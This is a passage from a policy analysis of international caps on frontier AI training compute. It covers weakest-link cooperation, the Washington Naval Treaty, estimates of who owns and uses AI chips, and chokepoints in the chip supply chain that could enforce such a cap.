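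A compute cap would be a weakest-link good if one forbidden training run anywhere could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose that universal restraint is worth 3 a year to each state, that holding back lowers a state's payoff by 1, and that the benefit disappears if anyone races. Each state gets 2 while all of them hold back. If one starts racing, its own payoff falls from 2 to 0, and the others lose 1 a year until they stop holding back. They have no reason to forgive a state that goes on racing, because their own restraint no longer benefits them.

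Any number of governments could keep a cap if they all saw the payoffs this way and trusted one another. But a single government that valued racing at more than 2 would ruin the cap for the rest. Having few capable states helps because fewer governments might value racing that highly, but it doesn't help if one of those states is missing from the agreement.

A state outside the agreement does less damage the further behind it is in AI development. Two signatories gain nothing from restraint if a third state is already training at the frontier. They gain about two years if the third state is two years behind, which is roughly where Scher and colleagues place the next closest actor after China.

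Bringing in the last capable state may require weaker terms. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, model a leading state that decides how much to demand of the states contributing to a shared good, knowing that some will refuse if it asks for too much. A very large leader chooses a narrow coalition whose members contribute heavily, while a smaller leader chooses a broader coalition and asks less of each member. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is a heavy demand, and a leader might prefer to impose it on a few willing states. But a weakest-link good needs every capable state, so the leader has to loosen the terms until the last one accepts, pay it to join, or find a way to stop it from racing.

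### Where larger groups do better

Olson's argument against large groups works best for goods that cost more when more people share them. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, give the example of a university department whose members must share all their computer terminals. If half of them want to work at any one time, a department of ten needs five terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. A professor who buys one terminal for $500 improves her access by a tenth in the small department and by only a hundredth in the large one. To justify buying the terminal, she would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one.

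Many collective goods cost the same however many people use them, a property Oliver and Marwell call jointness of supply. Suppose one user in 100 would be willing and able to pay for connecting a computer center to an international network. A center with ten users has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person. The chance rises to about 60 percent with 100 users, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. The larger group is more likely to get the connection because it is more likely to include somebody with unusually strong interest and ample funds.

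Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, reach a similar conclusion about groups that compete for a prize, such as rival lobbies. In their model, larger groups are more likely to win if the cost of effort rises at least as fast as the square of the effort, even if the winners must divide the whole prize. If costs rise more slowly, larger groups still have the advantage if the prize is public enough, meaning that one member's enjoyment takes little from the others.

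Because each state's cost is the square of its effort, splitting the work among more states lowers the total cost. If two states split 12 units of effort equally, each supplies 6 at a cost of 36, for a total of 72. If six states split it, each supplies 2 at a cost of 4, for a total of 24.

Parts of a compute cap resemble these examples. A method for checking what a chip has been running costs about the same to develop whether two governments use it or 50 do. Qualified inspectors are scarce, so one country would find it increasingly expensive to supply them all. More members should make these tasks easier to fund, although each state must still restrain its own projects. A sensible design might therefore have many states pay for verification even if only a few had frontier projects to restrain.

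### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good historical test because it had few parties and limited something large and countable. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so the treaty relied on governments to report what they were building and had no international inspectors.

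The five powers agreed in about twelve weeks. A naval race was expensive for governments still paying for the First World War, and in Fearon's model that expense makes holding out less attractive. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the Americans knew that Japan, which asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage, would accept 60 percent if it had to. Japan did accept 60 percent, in return for limits on American and British fortifications in the western Pacific. The negotiations were quick partly because there were few parties, but also because the Americans knew the lowest terms Japan would accept.

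The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of five naval rivals until the end of 1936, which was a considerable success. But competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A 1927 conference failed to close this gap because Britain and the United States disagreed over what kinds of cruiser to allow. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed on cruiser limits in 1930, but France and Italy did not accept them. Although there were only five parties, they had to bargain again over each new class of ship.

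The treaty ended because Japan openly left it, not because of secret cheating, though Japan had built some cruisers above the permitted size. Many Japanese naval officers resented the 60 percent ratio, and in talks in 1934 Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain, which refused. Fearon's model suggests that when states would suffer equally from having no agreement, an unequal agreement is harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to break it. The ratio also stated each power's relative position exactly, which probably made the treaty harder to sustain.

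In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to leave the treaty. Under the treaty's terms, notice by one member ended it for all five, so it was a weakest-link agreement in law as well as in practice. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that limited the size of ships but no longer capped total tonnage, and it allowed them to exceed its limits if an outsider did. Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in 1937.

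It is hard to say how much the number of parties explains Japan's departure from the naval treaty. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and its aims in Asia had grown, so an agreement with only one other power might have failed as well. Japan left despite the threat of an American response, which proved real when Congress voted in 1940 to expand the US Navy by about 70 percent. The treaty provided no penalty other than building more ships. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil but did not cut off sales until 1941.

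## How many states and firms can train frontier models

Premise 1 is that few actors can train frontier models, but the number depends on how large a training run a treaty forbids and which actors it counts. An AI chip can be in Malaysia, belong to an American company and train a Chinese company's model, and a treaty could count any of the three. The naval powers of 1922 could easily tell whose battleships they were counting, because each ship belonged to one navy, which crewed it and kept it in its own ports.

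### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz, who published it in October 2026, combined customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. They needed the production data because chips that China makes for itself never cross a border. Customs records can show where chips were shipped, but not who later uses them remotely from another country.

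Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated, mostly from reported revenue, how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei had delivered. It then divided them among buyers using company filings, capital spending and analysts' reports. It counted the chips in H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and put the total at about 20 million by the end of 2025. It estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of that total, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, and their share had been falling.

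The 71 and 72 percent figures are close by coincidence. The first covers five companies' chips worldwide, and the second covers all chips in the United States.

Both the total and the shares are uncertain. Nvidia can book a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, some time before anyone switches the chips on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is three months, and about 12 million if it is six.

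Owners often rent their chips out, so Epoch AI made a third set of estimates for the companies that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
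| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives an estimate of 1.64 million, calculated separately from OpenAI's reported cloud spending. The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it relies mainly on an estimate that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its own investors in a memo. The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, well under half of the world's stock. Much of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems, smaller language models and other kinds of AI.

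### Why estimates of China's share differ

Epoch AI's 5 percent is a little over 1 million H100-equivalents and covers chips that Chinese companies bought openly, including Huawei chips. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is right, counting them would raise the share to between 8 and 9 percent. That is close to the 10 percent from customs and production data, which count chips by where they arrive rather than by who officially bought them.

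None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate because renting them was generally legal at the time. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and rented ones. That is 14 percent of 20 million, though the estimate dates from April 2026 and may include some chips delivered after the period Epoch AI's total covers. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute needed to train and run China's models, came to nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk still claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

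The narrow figure covers chips physically in China, which inspectors there could hope to find. The broad figure adds the chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere, which China's government could also order them to stop using.

### Four ways to count

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply-chain companies are headquartered with where the work takes place. It divides the chain into 137 elements, such as chip design or helium. Swiss companies supply nine of these, but only one is supplied from within Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four are supplied from within Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its work is enough to establish that a government has control.

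For a compute cap, it helps to separate owners from developers as well.

| What to count | Approximate result | What a treaty needs from them |
|---|---|---|
| States that host the chips | United States 72%, China 10%, all others 18% | Access for inspectors |
| States with legal authority over the owners | United States at least 71%, China just over 5% | Laws that bind the owners |
| Firms that own the chips | Five American firms with 71% | Reports on who rents how much |
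| Firms that train frontier models, often on rented chips | Five American developers with the most compute, and several Chinese ones with less | Training runs below the cap |

Legal authority matters most for reaching an agreement, because governments that have it can sign a treaty and then license or forbid training runs at home. Counting by legal authority supports Premise 1. All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates are American, and Epoch AI (2026) believes that they had more compute than any others in 2025 and 2026. It cites the leading Chinese developers as an example of competitors that do well with less compute. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of models in Epoch AI's database of notable AI models and found that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. His total leaves out models whose training compute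 nobody has estimated, which is a real gap now that developers disclose so little.

A government's authority over its own companies reduces the number of players from many to few. If the US government can bind all five American developers, China has to negotiate with only one counterpart and watch for only one decision to defect.

Such authority is easier to have than to use. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, and that a week later it was unclear whether Commerce would enforce it. This is close to what Oye meant by a failure of control. The rule was aimed at foreigners, whereas a cap would require the same government to stop its own most valuable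 companies from doing what they most want to do.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A government could also require these companies to report any customer with enough chips for a forbidden training run, so that it would not have to rely on the developer's word. This works less well for Google DeepMind and Meta, which mostly use their own companies' chips.

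Renting also means that the list of capable developers can change without any chips moving. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor SpaceXAI. More than half of the world's AI compute was outside the five leading developers at the end of 2025, and other companies could rent or redirect some of it. A treaty that supervised only today's frontier developers would not cover companies that joined them this way.

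Countries that host AI supercomputers matter mostly for verification. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, had become marginal hosts of AI supercomputers, but it warned that a system's location doesn't determine who uses it. In the Malaysian state of Johor, for example, one of the sites where Chinese companies probably rent chips belongs to Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital backs. Malaysia could cut the site's power, the United States could refuse it new chips, and China could order its companies to stop training there. But a treaty between the United States and China alone would not give inspectors the right to enter it.

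### How the count depends on the cap

Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s during training. This is about 40 percent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing a compute cap by this figure gives the number of chips needed to reach the cap in 100 days.

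The rental costs below assume $2 per chip per hour, roughly the price in 2024. The last two columns are rough guesses. They count a state if it has authority over at least one of the firms.

| Cap | H100s needed for 100 days | Rental cost | Firms that could exceed it | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $1.4 million | Thousands | Most |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $140 million | A few dozen | Perhaps ten |
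| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | $700 million | About ten | Two |

These cost estimates are probably too low, especially since rental prices rose by about 30 percent in 2026. The same method gives $140,000 for 10^23 FLOP, while Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) estimates that training above that level costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Neither figure includes the experiments that come before a large run. The chip counts would be lower with newer hardware, because one of Nvidia's GB200 chips is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

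All five American developers could exceed 5 × 10^26 FLOP. SpaceXAI, the smallest, would need about a quarter of the chips it had at the end of 2025, and OpenAI would need about a twelfth of its own. Amazon and Microsoft also have more than enough chips, as well as their own AI divisions. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents would in principle allow 19 such runs at once, but many companies share them, and some clusters are too small for frontier training. ByteDance could probably manage one run, since ChinaTalk thinks it is the main customer of the two largest sites in Johor. Two or three other Chinese companies might also be able to.

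The available data set only a loose upper limit on how many firms and states could reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Companies outside China and the big five owned about 24 percent of the world's stock, or 4.8 million H100-equivalents. That would be enough for 165 companies if they each held an equal share, but their shares are certainly unequal. A state needs only 0.15 percent of the world's stock to reach 29,000, so even a state that hosts few chips might have enough.

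So many states and firms could train a model with 10^24 FLOP that there is hardly any point in counting them. Almost any government and thousands of companies and universities could pay the $1.4 million cost, and many, though not all, have people who know how to train a large model. *Compute & Hardware*, an online compilation of AI statistics, lists more than 30 models trained with around ten times as much compute by the middle of 2025. The level is also low compared with what the November 2026 rental rule allows. A data center abroad can give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of about 760 H100s before its chip supplier needs a license, and that many chips could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

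A high cap therefore has few potential violators, compared with a great many for a low cap. The difference matters most for chips that escape monitoring. If a treaty brought 99.9 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents under supervision, the remaining 20,000 could carry out 69 runs of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, but they would need about five months to complete one run of 10^26 FLOP.

Premise 1 gives little support to the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. The United States and China would still have authority over most of the world's chips, but enforcing the cap would also require nearly every other government to supervise its own companies, or some way to keep small clusters of chips out of unmonitored hands. Scher and colleagues attempt the second with their limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. With a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, two governments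 watching about ten companies might be enough for now. But developers could legally use 500 times as much compute for each model, which may be too much if Scher and colleagues are right about the risk.

The number of potential violators of any fixed cap also grows over time. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the chips it needs will have enough in about two years if it just keeps its share of the world's stock. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents, too few to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days even if it used them all. Two years later, it had enough for twelve such runs at once.

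Concentration can therefore rise by one measure and fall by another. The five largest owners' share of compute rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while more companies became able to exceed any given number of FLOP. The rising share is good evidence that a few companies will stay ahead, but for a cap fixed in FLOP, the number of companies able to exceed it matters more. Governments could keep that number roughly steady by raising the cap 3.3-fold every year, but the cap would then allow ever more capable models, even before better training methods reduce the compute they need.

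### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Chinese developers appear to be closer to American ones in capability than their training compute would lead one to expect. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which put the American lead at about 6.5 months. The United States had about 16 times as much training compute, which the institute estimated would normally give a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the smaller gap to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Heffernan's account is second-hand, but 6.5 months is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025.

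Other comparisons differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464. That 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Heffernan gives the gap as 2.7 percent, but this percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Arena measures which answers people like, which is probably a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. The American and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, and found it significantly less capable at cyber operations than the newest American models.

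Moonshot soon published Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Other leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also release open weights. The best open-weight models are therefore probably about as far behind the American frontier as the best Chinese models, or slightly further if some companies don't release their strongest models. Weights that are already public would remain available under a cap on training. Anyone who downloads them also benefits from the compute already used to train them, and could train them further using a smaller amount.

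Counting compute thus identifies the right two states, but it makes the second look weaker than it is. Negotiators who listed frontier developers by compute alone could also miss companies that matter. A developer such as Moonshot or DeepSeek might lack 145,000 spare H100-equivalents yet be only months behind developers that have them.

Compute may be a better guide to what would happen under a cap. Distillation helps a developer catch up with a stronger model but is much less helpful for surpassing it. If American developers stopped at the cap, Chinese developers could use distillation to close most of the remaining gap, but would then have to rely mainly on their own chips for further progress.

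## Where the chip supply chain narrows

Premise 3 is that AI chips pass through few suppliers. Companies in at least four countries work on an Nvidia chip before it reaches a data center, and some of these companies would be much easier to replace than others.

### When a concentrated market is a usable chokepoint

Suppose the United States wants to keep AI chips from a state that has broken a compute cap. A step in the supply chain gives it a usable chokepoint only if four conditions hold:

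1. Few suppliers perform the step, so a government can deal with all of them.
2. The target can't buy or build a close substitute before the loss of supply has done its work.
3. A government has legal authority over the suppliers and the institutions to use it.
4. Somebody can trace the output to whoever ends up with it.

Market share measures only the first condition. A company with 90 percent of a market offers little leverage if a rival could match its output within a year, and even a monopoly offers none if its government refuses to act. If nobody can trace the product, the target can buy it through a middleman.

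Whether one supplier can substitute for another depends on who is buying. Intel could take over some of TSMC's work for an American customer, but it can't do so for a state that Washington is trying to cut off, because Washington can order Intel not to supply that state either.

### From design to data center

The first step is designing the chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66 percent of their computing capacity.

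Nvidia's competitors are growing quickly. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU chips, while the American company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter and about a tenth of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Anthropic is by far the largest user of these chips. Google and Amazon each took about a decade to reach this scale. Google first used TPUs in 2015, and Amazon got into chip design that same year by buying Annapurna Labs.

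Designers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with specialized software. Most of it comes from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and from Siemens EDA, a German-owned company with deep American roots. A newcomer would have to reproduce decades of code and persuade chip manufacturers to share confidential details of their processes. The US Bureau of Industry and Security clarified in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it treats the license keys that unlock design software like the software itself. Washington can therefore stop a supplier from renewing the key to a program that a customer already has, but software is easy to copy, and a pirated copy may not need a key.

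The factory that makes the processor prints the chip's finest layers with ASML's EUV machines. Their mirrors come from Zeiss and their most powerful lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and ASML develops the light source in San Diego. A rival would have to replace these suppliers as well as ASML. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that led lithography before ASML, never brought an EUV machine to market. ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006, and chipmakers didn't start using EUV in mass production until around 2019.

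TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity for advanced processors, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its share of contract chipmaking revenue at 72.5 percent, but that figure includes older and simpler chips. Samsung has 5.9 percent of that revenue and China's SMIC has 5.4 percent.

TSMC has technically capable competitors. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had products made with 2-nanometer processes, the newest generation, on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. These were a laptop processor and a phone processor that the companies had designed themselves. Making much larger AI chips in volume for outside customers is harder, and those customers would need to adapt their designs to the new manufacturer's process. Still, Intel and Samsung make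 TSMC less of a monopoly than its market share suggests, at least for buyers in the United States and allied countries.

The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier Samsung had only 15 percent, so an established memory maker can gain share quickly. Counterpoint Research lists no fourth supplier of HBM. In the wider DRAM market, which includes ordinary memory, China's CXMT went from 4 percent to 10 percent over the same year, before slipping to 9 percent in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

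TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a piece of silicon that connects them. Epoch AI says TSMC essentially controls capacity for this packaging method, called CoWoS. Packaging and HBM limited AI chip production in 2025, but a shortage is not necessarily a chokepoint. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. A newcomer would need longer to build that capacity, but probably less time than it would need to learn to make the processors.

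Finally, companies such as Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan, or Dell and Supermicro in the United States, build the chips into servers. Several of them compete for the same orders, and no single one would be hard to replace.

The table ranks the steps from hardest to easiest to replace. The order is a judgment, and the middle rows could easily swap places.

| Step | Latest share | Governments with most authority | What replacing it has taken or would take |
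|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands, with Germany and the US over key parts | About 13 years from research machine to mass production, and only ASML has done it |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan | Intel and Samsung come closest, after decades in the business |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, US | Samsung more than doubled its share in a year, but from long experience |
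| Design software | Three companies with most of the market | US | Decades of code and access to manufacturers' data |
| Advanced packaging | Almost all TSMC | Taiwan | TSMC increased capacity almost fivefold in two years |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 66% of computing capacity | US | About ten years for Google and Amazon to reach millions of chips |
| Server assembly | Several companies, many of them Taiwanese | Taiwan, US | Another assembler |

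### Why Nvidia is a weaker chokepoint than ASML or TSMC

Chip design mostly requires skilled engineers, whom a company can hire, and good software, which it can license. Nvidia also has an advantage in CUDA, the programming system that many AI developers have built their code around. But Google DeepMind and Anthropic train leading models on other chips, so CUDA makes it harder for customers to switch but doesn't prevent it.

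Huawei is the best evidence, because it was trying to get around American controls. It designed its own Ascend AI chips but relied on TSMC for the processors and on imported HBM until the United States tightened its rules. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025 according to You et al., while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. You et al. suggest that the lower figure may count only chips made entirely within China. If so, about three-quarters of Huawei's chips that year still needed foreign parts.

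Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their chip designs to TSMC for manufacturing. If Nvidia refused to serve a state, the state could turn to another designer or set up its own, but if TSMC refused, the state would lose access to every design that needs TSMC's factories, including its own.

Restrictions on the steps that are hardest to replace also take the longest to have an effect. A state that can't buy finished chips is affected at once. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so a state whose designers lost access to TSMC might still receive almost four months of chips already in production. A state that can't buy EUV machines can keep using those it has for years, if it can maintain them.

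This delay also explains why If Anyone Builds It, a website that publishes a draft treaty on superintelligence with explanatory notes, recommends stricter limits on selling chipmaking equipment than on selling chips. Chips stay useful for AI development for only a few years, but a state that joined the treaty, built up its own chip industry and then withdrew could keep producing new chips for much longer.

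### Seeing who buys and refusing to sell

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) distinguishes two powers that a government can gain from a hub that others can't easily avoid. The "panopticon effect" lets it use the hub's records to see what others are doing, and the "chokepoint effect" lets it cut others off from the hub. Each requires authority over the hub and suitable laws and institutions at home.

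Their main example of both is SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it. SWIFT is based in Belgium, so the United States can use both powers fully only if its European allies agree. American companies and exchange points also carry much of the world's internet traffic, which lets the United States collect information without asking its allies. But it lacks the domestic institutions to order those companies to cut another country off.

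The United States has laws for both purposes in the chip industry. Otherwise the comparison with SWIFT is rather loose, and Farrell and Newman offer only anecdotal evidence about supply chains. Banks use SWIFT largely because other banks do, whereas nobody chooses TSMC because its other customers did. Farrell and Newman also mention that hubs improve as they do more work, which describes TSMC much better.

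The best point in the chip supply chain for monitoring may differ from the best point for blocking. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor output. Tracking every advanced wafer from TSMC would therefore lead mostly to phones and laptops, while tracking HBM would lead almost entirely to AI chips. *If Anyone Builds It* says that today's AI chips are easy to recognize because they have large amounts of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. It suggests monitoring HBM, processor fabrication and every later stage, as well as key inputs such as EUV machines.

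Suppliers often know only their direct customers, though. TSMC made processors that ended up in Huawei's chips, reportedly because another Chinese company had placed the order. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule to help chip manufacturers and packaging companies comply with the controls. Server assemblers know more about where chips go, but they can't see who rents them afterwards.

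Refusing to sell also gives the target a reason to look for alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Monitoring who buys gives a target less reason to look for alternatives, since it can keep buying.

A state targeted by export controls may have a chokepoint of its own. In May 2025 the US government told makers of chip design software that they would need licenses to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network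 for bargaining advantage, and both governments held such a position. A state that broke a compute cap might use its own chokepoint to get sanctions lifted.

### How American rules apply to foreign-made chips

Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to China, even though the chip never enters the United States. Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* explains that the rules cover foreign-made goods, even those that contain nothing American, if they are the direct product of American software or technology, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself the direct product of such software or technology.

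The rules don't cover everything made with American tools. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out each rule as a combination of inputs, product and destination. In simplified form, TSMC needs an American license to sell an AI chip if:

- it made the chip with American technology, software or equipment,
- the chip is powerful enough to be on the American control list, and
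- TSMC knows that the chip is going to China or to another restricted destination or buyer.

An ordinary phone chip from the same factory would usually fail the second test, and an AI chip for a Japanese customer would fail the third.

Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make machines that every leading-edge chip factory uses to deposit, etch or inspect layers of material. This gives the United States its own chokepoint in chipmaking equipment, which it uses to control what foreign companies do with machines they have already bought.

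The US government has extended these rules several times. In 2020 it applied them to any company that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. In December 2024 it added more kinds of foreign-made chipmaking equipment, as well as HBM made outside the United States (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

The 2024 rules can apply to a machine because of a single chip inside it. Suppose a South Korean company builds an etching machine without American parts or designs, but the machine contains a controller chip from a factory that used American tools. The machine can then need an American license if certain blacklisted Chinese companies are involved in the sale, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024). Practically all modern chipmaking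 equipment contains chips, so a manufacturer would have difficulty escaping this rule by redesigning its product.

### Why other governments still have to agree

Foreign companies have good reason to obey these rules, because they could lose access to American equipment and customers. But enforcement abroad depends on their own governments.

American officials need permission to inspect a factory in Taiwan or to see Dutch customs records. They also have limited control over the engineers who service ASML's machines, which need regular maintenance. American rules restrict what US citizens may do to support advanced chipmaking in China, but most of ASML's engineers aren't American, so the Dutch government has the most direct authority over their work. The United States also relied on Dutch consent in 2019, when the Netherlands let ASML's license to ship an EUV machine to China expire under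 American pressure.

A government can also tell its companies not to comply. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies. European Union law forbids European companies to obey some of those sanctions, but many obeyed them anyway for fear of losing American business. A direct conflict over ASML would be riskier for the United States, because American chipmakers need ASML's machines as much as ASML needs American parts.

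The United States has mostly tried to avoid such conflicts. It negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own, and its 2024 equipment rules exempt exports from both countries. South Korea's position is more awkward because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States exempted some foreign-owned factories in China from certain controls in 2023, but that its 2024 rules extended controls to South Korean companies operating there.

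These governments' consent would matter even more for a cap that also bound the United States, because no American rule can punish Washington for breaking an agreement. The Netherlands could refuse to sell the United States EUV machines, Taiwan could refuse to make its processors, and South Korea could withhold HBM. Together they could badly damage American AI development, but all three depend on the United States for their defense. They seem unlikely to take these steps except under a treaty that Washington had already joined, and perhaps not even then.

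### Whether new plants weaken the chokepoint

TSMC is investing heavily in plants in Arizona and is also building in Japan and Germany, but more factories don't mean more independent suppliers. A new plant weakens the chokepoint against China only if its host government would let it supply China when other governments refused. The United States clearly wouldn't, and Japan and Germany probably wouldn't either. TSMC also planned the German plant for older kinds of chips, such as those used in cars.

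The Arizona plants should strengthen American control. Washington can regulate them directly, without relying on a foreign direct product rule or on Taiwan's cooperation. They would also keep some production going if a war or blockade stopped exports from Taiwan. The plants still need ASML's machines, and most of the high-bandwidth memory used with their processors comes from South Korean companies, so the Netherlands and South Korea keep their influence.

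Inspectors would have only a few more sites to visit. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that only two or three plants can run the process that makes most AI chips, and inspectors could manage even twice that number.

Every advanced wafer that TSMC or Intel can make in the United States reduces what Taiwan could withhold if the US government broke a cap. Chip plants in the United States therefore make a cap harder to enforce against the United States, even as they make it easier to enforce against China, and China might demand something in return before signing.

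New capacity could also make suppliers less willing to turn customers away. They lose little by doing so now, because TSMC's most important advanced production lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026 and memory makers can sell everything they produce at very high prices. Counterpoint Research expects memory to stay scarce because the main new factories won't open until 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Once those factories open, a company with idle production lines would lose sales each time its government told it to refuse a customer, so it would have more reason to lobby against the order.

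## How control of chip supply could enforce a shared cap

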